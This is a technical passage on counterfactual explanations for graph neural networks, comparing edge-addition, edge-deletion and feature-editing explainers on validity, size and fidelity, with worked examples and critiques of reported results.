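The simplified model of Zhang and colleagues, which sums the neighbours' contributions, also shows why adding edges can be effective. Suppose the target's score for its predicted class is m, the prediction flips once the score reaches 0, and connecting the target to any of several suitable nodes lowers the score by at least γ. Then m/γ additions, rounded up, are enough. With m = 2 and γ = 0.7, three additions flip the prediction, even if the target has 50 neighbours that all support its current class and deleting a few of them would not change the prediction.

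Permitting additions can still raise or lower the average size. Suppose the ten flip costs from the start of this section are for deletions only, and the budget is 3. Validity is then 0.7 and the mean size is 1.57. If permitting additions changed the last four costs from 3, 5, 8 and infinity to 1, 2, 2 and 1, validity would rise to 1 and the mean size would fall to 1.4. If those four costs all became 3 instead, validity would also rise to 1, but the mean size would rise to 2. In both cases, no node would need more edits than before.

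Verma and colleagues saw both outcomes when they tested InduCE with and without additions. InduCE has one version that trains separately for each target node and another that trains once and then explains new nodes without further training.

| Training and dataset | Deletions only: flipped / mean size | Additions and deletions: flipped / mean size |
|---|---|---|
| Per node, Tree-Cycles | 100% / 1.40 | 100% / 1.01 |
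| Per node, Tree-Grid | 100% / 1.24 | 100% / 1.02 |
| Per node, BA-Shapes | 93.4% / 1.42 | 100% / 1.30 |
| Once, Tree-Cycles | 63.7% / 1.67 | 100% / 2.31 |
| Once, Tree-Grid | 83.7% / 6.38 | 100% / 4.67 |
| Once, BA-Shapes | 59.2% / 3.37 | 97.4% / 4.37 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that additions reduce explanation size, because both versions flipped every node, so the averages cover the same nodes. On BA-Shapes with training per node, additions increased validity and reduced explanation size. In the fourth and sixth rows, the average size increased, but many more nodes flipped, so the explanations for nodes that flipped without additions may not have got larger.

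On all six datasets that Zhang and colleagues tested, ATEX-CF also flipped the predictions for more nodes than CF-GNNExplainer did, and it used fewer edits on average. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, ATEX-CF flipped 90% of the nodes with an average of 1.20 edits, while CF-GNNExplainer flipped 45% with an average of 1.56. The two explainers also differ in ways other than which edits they allow, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of allowing additions.

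### When additions make the search harder

Allowing additions greatly increases the number of possible edits. Verma and colleagues count about 17 possible additions for every possible deletion on Tree-Cycles and 66 on BA-Shapes. An explainer that handled deletions well may not handle so many options.

Verma and colleagues tested this by modifying CF-GNNExplainer so that it could add edges. The modified version flipped no predictions on Tree-Cycles or Tree-Grid. On BA-Shapes, it flipped about 62%, almost the same as before, but its average explanation size grew from 1.31 edits to 6,315. CF² improved on Tree-Cycles, flipping 86% of predictions instead of 24%, but its average explanation size rose from 4.18 edits to 28.34. They attribute these problems to learning all the edits at once, whereas InduCE chooses them one at a time and accounts for what each one adds.

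The choice of candidate additions matters too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GOttack's suggestions with random additions, ATEX-CF's validity on Cora with a budget of 5 fell from 0.69 to 0.46, only slightly above the 0.43 it reached with deletions alone.

More basically, the original CF-GNNExplainer cannot add edges. It multiplies each edge's rounded score by the corresponding entry in the adjacency matrix. That entry is 0 for a missing edge, so the product and its gradient are always 0. XPlore, the method of De Sanctis and colleagues, instead starts its scores from the existing graph, which lets the search add or remove any edge.

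The edge-only version of XPlore had much higher validity than CF-GNNExplainer on some whole-graph tasks, including Tree-Cycles, where it reached 99.7% compared with 50.0%. But De Sanctis and colleagues note that XPlore generally makes many edits. Its starting point may be one reason. Missing edges begin with scores close to 0, the threshold for adding them, and random noise puts about half of them above it. For a graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges, the first candidate would therefore add almost 140 edges. The search may flip the prediction immediately and then have to remove most of these edges to reach a small counterfactual.

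On Proteins, however, even this many additions raised validity only from 16.4% to 17.1%, probably because the model relied mainly on node features, so editing edges could rarely change its prediction.

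## Why do the smallest flips often have low fidelity?

The smallest counterfactual for a node often makes the new class only slightly more probable than the original one. An explainer that minimises the number of edits can stop as soon as the prediction flips, when the original class may still have a probability of almost 0.5. Probability-drop fidelity, p(G) − p(G′), is then low even though the counterfactual is valid and small.

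In the five-node example, one deletion is enough to flip the prediction, but further deletions keep lowering the probability of class 1:

| Edges deleted | Probability of class 1 | Total drop | Drop added by the last deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| v–a | 0.378 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| v–a and v–b | 0.103 | 0.520 | 0.275 |
| v–a, v–b and v–c | 0.004 | 0.618 | 0.098 |

The second and third deletions don't change validity, but they raise the drop from 0.245 to 0.618. Ordering these counterfactuals from smallest to largest therefore also orders them from lowest to highest fidelity.

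CF-GNNExplainer tends to return counterfactuals near the first row because its prediction loss is 0 once the prediction flips, and it keeps the counterfactual with the fewest deletions. If two counterfactuals have equally few deletions, the pseudocode from Lucic and colleagues keeps the later one, even if the earlier one had a larger drop.

### How large the drop can be

With two classes, the original class has a probability of at most 0.5 after a flip. The drop must therefore lie in this range:

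p(G) − 0.5 ≤ drop ≤ p(G)

Both limits depend on how confident the model was before the edits. The drop is between 0.122 and 0.622 for a flip from 0.622, and between 0.49 and 0.99 for a flip from 0.99. Even the lowest-scoring flip from 0.99 scores twice as high as deleting v–a.

With more classes, the drop also depends on the runner-up. At the decision boundary, the original class and the runner-up have the same probability. If the runner-up has a share ρ of all the probability outside the original class at that point, then

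drop at the boundary = p(G) − ρ/(1 + ρ)

Suppose the model gives a Cora paper's predicted topic a probability of 0.9. If one other topic has all the remaining probability, ρ is 1 and the drop at the boundary is 0.4. If the other six topics share it equally, ρ is 1/6, so the original topic has to fall to 1/7 before the prediction can flip, and the drop is 0.757. The drops differ even though the model was equally confident in both cases and both edits only just reach the boundary.

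Edits are discrete, so a counterfactual usually goes past the decision boundary, by an amount that depends on how strong its edits are. If none of its edits is redundant, undoing any one restores the original prediction, so with two classes the final probability can be below 0.5 by at most the effect of that edit. In the earlier variant of the five-node graph, connecting v to both e and f flips the prediction, and both additions are needed. Each has a weak effect, so the probability ends at 0.482, a drop of only 0.140. This counterfactual uses more edits than the deletion of v–a but produces a smaller drop.

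The smallest flip can also have high fidelity if its edit has a strong effect. If the five-node model used sigmoid(100(s − 0.55)), deleting v–a would lower the probability of class 1 from 0.993 to 0.007. The smallest flip would then have a drop of 0.987, and further edits could add at most 0.007.

### Three explainers on four datasets

Villia and colleagues compared the number of edits and the drop in probability on node predictions for CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and D4Explainer. Only D4Explainer can add edges. Both figures are averages over the nodes each explainer flipped, using the best counterfactual if it found several. The table also gives their minimality score, the share of subsets of the edits that leave the prediction unchanged.

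| Dataset | Explainer | Validity | Drop | Edits | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 1.00 | 0.493 | 1.10 | 0.513 |
| BA-Shapes | CF² | 0.686 | 0.792 | 22.85 | 0.011 |
| BA-Shapes | D4Explainer | 0.530 | 1.000 | 34.9 | 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.387 | 0.984 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 0.352 | 0.954 | 4.65 | 0.004 |
| Tree-Cycles | D4Explainer | 1.000 | 0.198 | 1.33 | 0.904 |
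| Cora | CF-GNNExplainer | 1.00 | 0.137 | 2.73 | 0.066 |
| Cora | CF² | 0.042 | 0.015 | 1.20 | 0.098 |
| PubMed | CF-GNNExplainer | 1.00 | 0.471 | 2.26 | 0.223 |
| PubMed | CF² | 0.881 | not reported | 6.61 | 0.039 |

The results suggest a trade-off on BA-Shapes, where the drop in probability rises with the number of edits while validity falls. The drop doesn't follow this pattern on Tree-Cycles, where CF-GNNExplainer makes the fewest edits and has the largest drop. CF² makes almost four more edits there without a larger drop, probably because a single deletion can already take the probability close to 0.

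These averages cover different nodes, so they can't show what a larger edit set would do for the same node. The limits on the drop make it possible to estimate how much this matters.

On BA-Shapes, D4Explainer's average drop of 1.000 means that the model gave a probability near 1 to its original prediction for every node D4Explainer flipped. Flipping such a node requires a drop of at least about 0.5. If CF-GNNExplainer was tested on the same nodes and the same model, its average drop on the nodes that D4Explainer flipped was therefore at least 0.5. It was at most about 0.93 (0.493/0.530), assuming the average drop on the remaining nodes was not negative. So D4Explainer's larger edit sets produced larger drops on these nodes, by somewhere between 0.07 and 0.5 on average. The rest of the 0.507 gap would come from the easier nodes that only CF-GNNExplainer flipped.

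The Tree-Cycles results for CF-GNNExplainer and D4Explainer are hard to reconcile. CF-GNNExplainer's average drop of 0.984 means that the model's original confidence averaged at least 0.984 on the nodes it flipped. D4Explainer flipped every node, and because the dataset has two classes, each flip must have brought confidence in the original class to 0.5 or below. Its drop on those same nodes must therefore have averaged at least 0.484. They make up 38.7% of the nodes, which accounts for 0.187 of D4Explainer's overall average of 0.198. On the other 61.3%, the drop would have to average less than 0.02, so the model's original confidence could average no more than about 0.52.

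The running times discussed earlier suggest that the two explainers may have been tested on different nodes, but the results for CF² lead to a similar conclusion. CF² seems to have been tested on all 88 test nodes, and it flipped 35.2% of them with an average drop of 0.954. D4Explainer's drop on the remaining nodes would then have to average less than 0.06.

Tan and colleagues report 98% accuracy on this benchmark, so it would be strange for a model to be nearly certain about a third of the nodes and nearly undecided about the rest. It seems more likely that D4Explainer used a different trained model or calculated its drop differently. The difference between 0.984 and 0.198 is therefore weak evidence about the explainers.

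### What the minimality scores add

Edits made after the flip are redundant for changing the class, so a larger drop can reduce minimality. D4Explainer's minimality of 0.000 on BA-Shapes fits this pattern, because almost every subset of its edits also flips the prediction. Most subsets of 35 edits contain between 12 and 23, so the score mainly measures whether about half of the edits would work, not whether one or two would. Villia and colleagues suggest that the explanations are large because BA-Shapes has many classes (five according to their text, four according to their dataset table), but CF-GNNExplainer needed only 1.10 deletions on the same benchmark.

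The Tree-Cycles scores of 0.904 for D4Explainer and 0.500 for CF-GNNExplainer seem to come from the two different versions of the score described earlier, so D4Explainer's higher number may not mean it did better. D4Explainer made 1.33 edits on average, so it could score at most about 0.58 if the complete set of edits counted as a subset. If the complete set did not count, CF-GNNExplainer's one-edge counterfactuals would all score 1, and it would score higher than D4Explainer.

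The minimality and size columns also describe different counterfactuals. Size is measured on the best one for each node, while minimality is averaged over every counterfactual the explainer found. This may be why CF-GNNExplainer scores only 0.066 on Cora with an average of 2.73 deletions. For a set of three edits, the empty subset alone would contribute 1/8 = 0.125, so larger sets must have brought the average down.

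### Comparing explainers that flip everything

The study's whole-graph experiments allow a fairer comparison. When two explainers flip every prediction, their averages cover the same graphs if both received the same test set. The next table therefore includes only explainers with a validity of 1. The datasets are BA-2Motifs and three variants of it. Two variants add other motifs, and one adds a third class for graphs whose motif is missing an edge.

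| Dataset | Random: edits / drop | GCFExplainer: edits / drop | D4Explainer: edits / drop | RSGG-CE: edits / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1 / 0.82 | 4.3 / 0.83 | – | – |
| BA-2Motifs-3Classes | 1 / 0.64 | 1.44 / 0.56 | 1 / 0.77 | 8.37 / 0.80 |
| BA-3Motifs | 1.27 / 0.69 | 1 / 0.72 | 8.39 / 0.87 | – |
| BA-4Motifs | 1.24 / 0.78 | 1 / 0.75 | 5.77 / 0.89 | 4.29 / 0.80 |

The random baseline stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so it shows how large the drop is without any attempt to increase it. On BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs, D4Explainer made about five to seven more edits than the baseline, and its drop was larger by 0.18 and 0.11 respectively, as expected from the five-node example.

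But extra edits do not always increase fidelity much. On BA-2Motifs, GCFExplainer made more than three additional edits for a gain of 0.01. Choosing a better edit did increase fidelity on BA-2Motifs-3Classes, where D4Explainer had a drop of 0.77 and the random baseline had 0.64, both with one edit per graph.

### Raising the drop without adding edits

Two equally small counterfactuals can lower the predicted probability by different amounts. In the five-node model, suppose a has feature 1.2, b and c have 0.9, and d still has 0. The average is still 0.6, so the model's original probability for class 1 is still 0.622. Deleting v–b flips the prediction with a drop of 0.185, and deleting v–a flips it with a drop of 0.354. Both deletions are valid and remove one edge, so an explainer that broke ties by probability drop would choose v–a.

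For a fixed number of edits, then, fidelity depends on which edits the explainer picks. Bajaj and colleagues tested this by comparing explainers that delete the same share of edges. Their own method, RCExplainer, searches for a small set of edges whose removal lowers the model's confidence as much as possible. It trains a neural network on many graphs at once, and this network then gives each edge a probability of belonging to the explanation. Its loss for one graph is

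λ L_same + (1 − λ) L_opp + β R_sparse + μ R_discrete

L_same is low if the explanation's edges alone keep the graph on the original side of the model's decision boundaries. L_opp is low if removing those edges takes the graph across a boundary. R_sparse penalises the number of edges, and R_discrete pushes the edge weights towards 0 or 1. Unlike the prediction loss in CF-GNNExplainer, L_opp continues to fall as the graph moves further past the boundary, which favours going beyond a narrow flip.

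RCExplainer had the largest drop at every level of sparsity on two molecular datasets, Mutagenicity and NCI1, and on BA-2Motifs. CF-GNNExplainer generally came second. A version of RCExplainer that used the model's confidence directly instead of its decision boundaries had a smaller drop with the same share of edges deleted. For node predictions on BA-Community, a synthetic graph with eight classes, sampling 50 boundaries instead of 10 also made the drop larger at a given sparsity.

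The matching was less exact for two of the other methods, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer. These methods do not rank all the edges, so Bajaj and colleagues could not set the explanation size precisely and instead selected graphs whose explanations had similar sparsity. Those comparisons may therefore involve different graphs. Bajaj and colleagues also calculated the drop only for graphs in the positive class, such as mutagenic molecules.

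The weight λ creates another conflict, because a high λ favours edges that preserve the prediction on their own, and these may not be the edges whose removal lowers the probability most. On BA-2Motifs, across values of λ from 0.01 to 0.90, the drop in probability was largest at 0.1 and smallest at 0.9.

### Why few edges are often not sufficient

Small counterfactuals also often do badly on Fidelity−, which tests sufficiency. In the five-node example, the edge v–a is necessary but not sufficient, while v–a and v–b together are necessary and sufficient. An explanation that must meet both requirements therefore needs two edges here, while the smallest flip needs only one.

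How strong this conflict is depends on the rule that the model has learned. Suppose it predicts class 1 when at least k of n particular edges are present. Then

- keeping k of these edges is enough to preserve the prediction
- deleting n − k + 1 of them is enough to flip it
- a set that does both needs as many edges as the larger of these two numbers.

If the model predicts class 1 only when all six edges of a six-node cycle are present, deleting one edge flips the prediction, but an explanation needs all six edges to preserve it. If any one of the six edges is enough for class 1, an explanation needs only one edge, but flipping the prediction takes six deletions. If class 1 requires at least k = 3 of n = 5 edges, it takes three deletions to flip the prediction and three edges to preserve it, so the smallest necessary set is also sufficient.

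The conflict therefore comes partly from the model, so even a perfect search would not remove it. It should be strongest when the prediction depends on many edges being present together, as with cycles and some chemical groups.

### How CF² combines the two requirements

CF², the method of Tan and colleagues, looks for a small set of edges that is both necessary and sufficient. Leaving out its separate mask for features, it minimises

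‖M‖₁ + λ(α L_f + (1 − α) L_c)

M gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, and the first term adds up these weights to penalise large explanations. L_f measures how far the explanation is from being sufficient, and L_c how far it is from being necessary:

L_f = max(0, 0.5 + p_other(G_S) − p(G_S))

L_c = max(0, 0.5 + p(G∖S) − p_other(G∖S))

G_S is the graph with only the explanation's edges, and G∖S is the graph without them. As before, p is the probability of the originally predicted class, and p_other is the highest probability among the other classes.

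The 0.5 is a margin, so L_c reaches 0 only when another class's probability exceeds the original class's by at least 0.5. With two classes, the original class must have a probability of 0.25 or less. L_c therefore favors going well past the decision boundary, even without the sufficiency requirement. This may help explain CF²'s larger drop on BA-Shapes in the experiments of Villia and colleagues, who used the same margin.

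The table below gives the objective for the five-node graph with α = 0.6, the value used in the original experiments. Each edge is either fully in or fully out of the explanation, and counts once.

| Edges in the explanation | L_f | L_c | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.492 | 0.745 | 1.193λ |
| v–a | 0.745 | 0.255 | 1 + 0.549λ |
| v–a and v–b | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| v–a, v–b and v–c | 0 | 0 | 3 |

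The best choice is to return nothing when λ is below about 1.55, the single edge v–a between 1.55 and 1.82, and the pair above 1.82. The third edge never helps, because two edges already satisfy both margins.

The margin alone can make the explanation larger. With α = 0, the objective doesn't include sufficiency, but the pair still scores better than the single edge once λ exceeds about 3.9. An explainer that only had to cross the boundary would stop at one edge.

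Tan and colleagues chose λ separately for each dataset to bring the size penalty and the other losses to a similar scale. The values ranged from 20 on NCI1 to 1,000 on a filtered set of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules. With λ = 500, as on Tree-Cycles and BA-Shapes, reducing the weighted loss by 0.01 offsets the penalty for five extra edges. Tan and colleagues also varied α on BA-Shapes and the filtered molecules. Every value they tried between 0 and 1 gave better explanations than either extreme, and the exact choice made little difference.

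Their 2022 comparison also included GNNExplainer and Gem, which trains a neural network to generate explanations. Both methods need the number of edges to be set in advance. The table shows the average size of each method's explanations and the share that were sufficient.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | GNNExplainer | Gem | CF² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 3.44 edges, 31.9% | 6 edges, 59.7% | 6 edges, 29.9% | 5.81 edges, 81.9% |
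| BA-Shapes | 5.79 edges, 41.1% | 6 edges, 45.6% | 6 edges, 52.3% | 6.21 edges, 68.2% |
| CiteSeer | 2.58 edges, 82.0% | 5 edges, 90.1% | 5 edges, 72.7% | 3.18 edges, 94.5% |
| Filtered molecules | 7.72 edges, 7.5% | 15 edges, 97.4% | 15 edges, 76.4% | 14.95 edges, 100% |
| NCI1 | 7.75 edges, 31.4% | 15 edges, 62.2% | 15 edges, 52.2% | 17.70 edges, 63.8% |

Tree-Cycles gives the clearest comparison because all four methods flipped the prediction for every tested node. CF²'s explanations had about as many edges as a complete cycle and were sufficient for 82% of nodes, while CF-GNNExplainer's were smaller but sufficient for only 32%. The trade-off is stronger on the filtered molecules, where CF-GNNExplainer used about half as many edges as CF² and its explanations were almost never sufficient.

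Small size accounts for only part of the low sufficiency, though. On Tree-Cycles, Gem used six edges and did slightly worse than CF-GNNExplainer, which used 3.44. On BA-Shapes, CF² used only 0.42 more edges than CF-GNNExplainer but raised sufficiency from 41% to 68%. On CiteSeer, CF²'s explanations were smaller than GNNExplainer's and more often sufficient. Some of CF-GNNExplainer's low sufficiency therefore comes from which edges it selects, since nothing in its method favors edges that would preserve the prediction.

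### Avoiding fixed weights

Choosing α fixes the relative weight of necessity and sufficiency in advance. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with GNN-MOExp, which looks for Pareto-efficient explanations. An explanation is Pareto-efficient if no other is better on one objective without being worse on the other. The method needs only the model's predictions, and searches for a small subgraph together with a part of it to remove.

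Its first objective measures how closely the subgraph reproduces the model's original class probabilities. Its second measures how much the result changes when the chosen part is removed, divided by the size of that part. Dividing by size is meant to favour small removals, but whether it does depends on how the change is measured.

For the five-node graph, the probability drop per deleted edge is 0.245 for one deletion, 0.260 for two and 0.206 for three, so two deletions score best. Liu and colleagues instead use a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and grows without limit as a probability approaches 0. If the explanation is the whole five-node graph, the divergence per deletion is 0.245, 0.693 and 1.237, so deleting all three supporting edges scores best.

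They also rule out explanations that contain cycles, to avoid circular reasoning such as classifying each of two researchers by their link to the other. On Tree-Cycles, this would exclude the complete cycle, which may be the smallest sufficient explanation.

They wanted both properties because of a small user study in which ten people rated explanations for five Cora papers. Participants accepted explanations more readily when the subgraph reproduced the prediction well, and more readily still when removing the chosen part also had a large effect. The statistical tests seem to treat the 100 ratings per question as independent, although each person gave ten of them, so the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty.

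Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, criticise CF² for setting the balance by hand. Their method, NSEG, tries to maximise the probability that an explanation is necessary and sufficient at the same time. This is hard to calculate directly, so they use a lower bound:

P(necessary and sufficient) ≥ max(0, P(necessary) + P(sufficient) − 1)

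The same reasoning applies to separate scores for necessity and sufficiency. On CiteSeer, 71.0% of CF²'s explanations were necessary and 94.5% were sufficient, so at least 65.5% were both. For CF-GNNExplainer, the scores were 69.5% and 82.0%, so at least 51.5% were both. The harmonic mean that Tan and colleagues report does not show this minimum.

For edge explanations, NSEG's bound is roughly the model's probability for the original class when the graph keeps only the explanation's edges, minus that probability when those edges are removed. (The method also adds random noise to the edge weights.) In the five-node example, the difference is 0 for v–a, 0.660 for v–a and v–b, and 0.877 for all three supporting edges. The bound therefore favours a larger explanation than necessary, because it keeps increasing with the model's confidence even after both requirements are met.

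NSEG controls this with a size penalty. The user doesn't have to weigh necessity against sufficiency, but still has to weigh both against size by choosing the penalty's weight. The penalty would have to exceed 0.217 per edge to stop at two edges in the example. Cai and colleagues used 0.01 on Tree-Cycles, which would give three edges in the example.

On Tree-Grid, 99% of NSEG's explanations were necessary and all were sufficient, so the two requirements need not conflict if the explanation can be large enough. On Tree-Cycles, the fractional edge weights had perfect scores for both. After rounding the weights, 94% of the explanations were still sufficient, but removing them flipped the prediction for only 25% of the nodes.

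## What changes when node features can be edited as well as edges?

Editing node features can flip predictions that no set of edge deletions would change. In the earlier example where all five nodes have feature 1, deleting edges leaves the average at 1, but lowering every feature to 0.5 flips the prediction.

For models that average features, this works for almost any node. Suppose the explainer gives every node in the computation subgraph the same features x. The average of identical vectors is the same vector, so every layer computes what it would compute for an isolated node with features x. If isolated nodes with different features can get different classes, some set of feature edits therefore flips every node, whatever its edges. (The GCN weights neighbours by degree, so the argument is only approximate there.)

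Feature edits can therefore raise the limit on validity to 1, but a flip may require rewriting the whole neighbourhood.

### How COMBINEX weighs edges against features

COMBINEX, the method of Giorgi and colleagues, searches over edges and features together. It minimises

L = η L_CE + (1 − α) L_E + α L_X

L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the target class a high probability. The indicator η is 1 until the model assigns the edited graph to that class and 0 afterwards. L_E adds up how far each edge's weight has fallen below 1, and L_X penalises changes to the node features. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between these two penalties.

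For discrete features, such as whether a paper contains a word, the method passes the change through a tanh function to keep it bounded, and L_X measures the absolute change. These features are whole numbers in the final graph. The method changes continuous features directly, and L_X measures their mean squared change. Both types must stay between a minimum and a maximum set for each feature.

COMBINEX's printed algorithm sets η to 1 when the prediction already equals the target class, which is the reverse of the definition in the text. With the printed definition, nothing would push the search towards the target class at the start, because the features begin unchanged, where their penalty is zero, and the edge penalty only pulls the edge weights up towards 1. The code presumably follows the text, since COMBINEX flips nearly every prediction on many datasets.

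The five-node graph in which every feature is 1 illustrates the effect of α. The table lists the smallest total feature change needed to flip the prediction after each number of deletions.

| Edges deleted | Feature change still needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.45 |

Deletions alone never succeed here, but each one reduces the feature change needed by 0.45. If the objective weights each deletion by 1 − α and each unit of feature change by α, deleting an edge is worthwhile when 1 − α < 0.45α, or α > 0.69. The optimal counterfactual deletes all four edges above that value and none below it, so a small change in α can switch the explanation from one that combines edge deletions with feature changes to one that changes only features.

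Setting α to 1 in the formula removes the penalty on edge edits and keeps the full penalty on feature edits. Giorgi and colleagues say that their feature-only version fixes α at 1 so that only features change, but this setting alone would not prevent edge edits, so the version must block them in some other way.

### Changing α during the search

COMBINEX can also vary α over its 500 steps. With t for the current step and T for the total, the schedules are:

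- **Linear:** α = 1 − t/T.
- **Exponential:** α = e^(−t/δ), where δ controls how quickly α falls.
- **Sinusoidal:** α = 0.5(1 + cos(πt/T)), which falls from 1 to 0 along a smooth curve.
- **Dynamic:** α = 0 if the edge penalty is larger than the feature penalty, and 1 otherwise, so only the larger penalty applies.

The first three all reduce α, the weight on the feature penalty, as the search goes on. The algorithm keeps the counterfactual with the lowest loss so far, even though losses from different steps are computed with different values of α. A total feature change of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss when α is 1, while a change of 3 adds only 0.03 when α is 0.01. If the edge penalty is small by then, a late counterfactual with ten times as much feature change can replace the earlier one.

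### Results on CiteSeer

The table shows results for a GCN on CiteSeer papers. The default version keeps α constant. Distribution distance, discussed below, measures how far the counterfactual is from the average of the data.

| Explainer | Validity | Label-based fidelity | Node sparsity | Edge sparsity | Distribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMBINEX, features only | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.001 | – | 2.464 |
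| COMBINEX, default | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 5.620 |
| COMBINEX, linear | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 11.231 |
| COMBINEX, sinusoidal | 1.000 | 0.752 | 0.094 | 0.000 | 11.557 |
| COMBINEX, dynamic | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.095 | 0.000 | 10.997 |
| COMBINEX, exponential | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.313 | 0.000 | 27.121 |
| Random feature changes | 0.514 | 0.721 | 0.489 | – | 32.926 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.108 | 0.534 | – | 0.070 | 1.783 |

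The results for the α schedules are consistent with the formula. Linear and sinusoidal α both average 0.5 over the search and give almost the same results. The exponential schedule removes the feature penalty early if δ is small, and it changes 31% of all feature entries.

The version of Giorgi and colleagues' method that edits only node features does better than the default version, which also edits edges, although they credit their results to the balance between the two kinds of edit. The feature-only version flips just as many predictions while changing about four words per paper, compared with about 115 for the default. The default version could have returned the same small counterfactuals, since it permits every edit that the feature-only version does. Its larger edits therefore come from a weaker feature penalty or a worse search.

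An edge sparsity of 0.000 means that the joint versions changed almost no edges. In subgraphs with 20 edges, for example, a score below 0.0005 would mean that fewer than one node in 100 lost even a single edge. COMBINEX looks better than CF-GNNExplainer on edge sparsity, 0.000 against 0.070, because it flips the prediction by changing node features, which CF-GNNExplainer leaves unchanged.

One likely reason is that this model relies mostly on the words in each paper, as the random baselines suggested earlier. The penalties are also scaled differently. L_E is a sum, so each deleted edge adds at least 0.5 to it. The squared error for continuous features is a mean over all entries. In a subgraph of ten PubMed papers with 500 features each, changing one entry by 1 therefore adds only 1/5,000. If α were 0.5, deleting one edge would add at least as much to the loss as changing 2,500 entries by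 1. The same would happen with CiteSeer's discrete features if the code also averages the absolute changes.

Fidelity barely reflects these differences. Every COMBINEX version flips the prediction for every node, so fidelity mostly follows the model's accuracy and stays between 0.750 and 0.755, while node sparsity varies by a factor of about 300.

### CF² and the nodes it flips

CF² has higher fidelity than COMBINEX on CiteSeer with two other models. It scores 0.805 against 0.753 with a Chebyshev network, and 0.867 against 0.792 with a GraphConv network. But these scores are averaged only over nodes whose predictions were flipped. COMBINEX flips the prediction for every node, while CF² has a validity of only 0.210 with the Chebyshev network and 0.165 with GraphConv. If failures counted as 0, CF²'s fidelity would be about 0.17 and 0.14.

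COMBINEX may do as well as CF² on the nodes that both flip. With the Chebyshev network, its overall score of 0.753 could come from an average of 0.805 on the 21% of nodes that CF² flips and 0.739 on the rest.

Some of CF²'s flips may also come from feature edits. As noted earlier, the Chebyshev network's reported settings leave it unable to use edges, and every explainer restricted to edges has a validity of 0 with it on CiteSeer, Cora and PubMed. CF² still flips 9% to 21% of the nodes. The original CF² method learns masks for both features and edges, so feature masking would explain these flips. If so, CF²'s edge sparsity of 0.615 on CiteSeer describes edits that had no effect on the model.

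### Where feature edits still fail

COMBINEX's validity is below 1 in many of the full results reported by Giorgi and colleagues, although they write that it is 1 on all datasets and models. On PubMed, its versions flip the predictions for 65% to 66% of the nodes with a GCN. On Wiki, a network of web pages, some versions flip only 13% to 16% with a GraphConv network.

On PubMed, at least some of these failures occur because COMBINEX's search misses feature edits that would change the prediction. With the Chebyshev network, COMBINEX flips the prediction for at most 73% of the nodes, while random feature changes flip it for 99.8%, so such edits exist for nearly every node.

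In the same results, COMBINEX makes many small changes on PubMed, while the random baseline makes fewer but larger ones. COMBINEX changes about 11% of the feature entries and the random baseline only 3%, yet the random counterfactuals are about 17 times as far from the average of the data. PubMed's features are continuous, so a gradient search can change many entries by tiny amounts. On COIL-DEL, where each node has two continuous features, COMBINEX changes about 99% of the entries with most of its schedules, but node sparsity doesn't measure whether those changes are large or negligible.

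Editing features explains at most part of COMBINEX's advantage over CF-GNNExplainer. On Actor, a network linking actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages, CF-GNNExplainer changes a GCN's prediction for 27% of nodes, while random edge changes do so for 73%. Unless the random baseline also adds edges, CF-GNNExplainer misses many counterfactuals that need only edge deletions.

### What distribution distance measures

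Giorgi and colleagues define distribution distance as

distribution distance = ‖z(G′) − z̄‖₂

where z(G′) is a vector that represents the counterfactual graph and z̄ is the average of these vectors over the dataset. A low value should mean that the counterfactual resembles the data.

The results suggest that z is close to an average of the raw node features. For the random feature baseline on Cora, the distance is 18.6 to 18.8 with all three models, although their hidden layers differ in size. Switching half of Cora's 1,433 word features at random gives an average vector with about 0.5 in every position. The average paper contains few of these words, so its vector is close to zero, and the two vectors are about 0.5 × √1,433 = 18.9 apart.

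If this reading is right, deleting edges barely affects the distance, except by changing which nodes belong to the subgraph. CF-GNNExplainer's score on CiteSeer would then be low (1.783) because the method can't edit features, and the score wouldn't be evidence that the remaining citations are realistic.

The average can also be a poor reference point. If half the papers in a dataset had the value 0 for some feature and half had 10, a counterfactual with the value 5 would have a distance of 0 without resembling any real paper. The score is more useful for comparing COMBINEX's own versions, which flip the same nodes. That comparison confirms that the exponential schedule, with a score of 27.1, ends up almost as far from the data as random changes do.

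### Putting both kinds of edit on one scale

Adding edge sparsity and node sparsity together can make an explanation with far more edits count as the smaller one. In a CiteSeer subgraph with ten papers and 20 edges, deleting one citation would score 1/20 = 0.05, while changing 115 words in every paper, or 1,150 edits in total, would score 0.031.

A fixed exchange rate avoids this by stating how many feature changes count as much as one edge. At four words per paper, the feature-only version of COMBINEX would change about 40 words in the same subgraph, which is a smaller explanation than a single deletion only if a deletion counts for more than 40 words. For the default version to be smaller, a deletion would have to count for more than 1,150. Readers who disagree about the rate can then see where the ranking changes.

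Another approach is to divide each change by how much that quantity normally varies. Wachter and colleagues did this for tabular data, using each feature's median absolute deviation. It fails for any word that appears in fewer than half of the papers, because that word's median absolute deviation is 0. It also doesn't specify how much a single edge normally varies.

Researchers could instead measure each edit by its effect on the model. In the original five-node example, deleting v–a lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.5, and so does lowering a's feature by 0.5, so the deletion would count the same as a feature change of 0.5. But any set of edits that just reaches the decision boundary would then have the same total size, whether it contains one edit or a thousand.

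The choice of scale matters less if a paper reports the smallest feature change needed for each number of edge edits, as the table of deletions above does for one node. This takes several searches per node, but it shows the trade-off between feature changes and edge edits directly, without having to weight one against the other.

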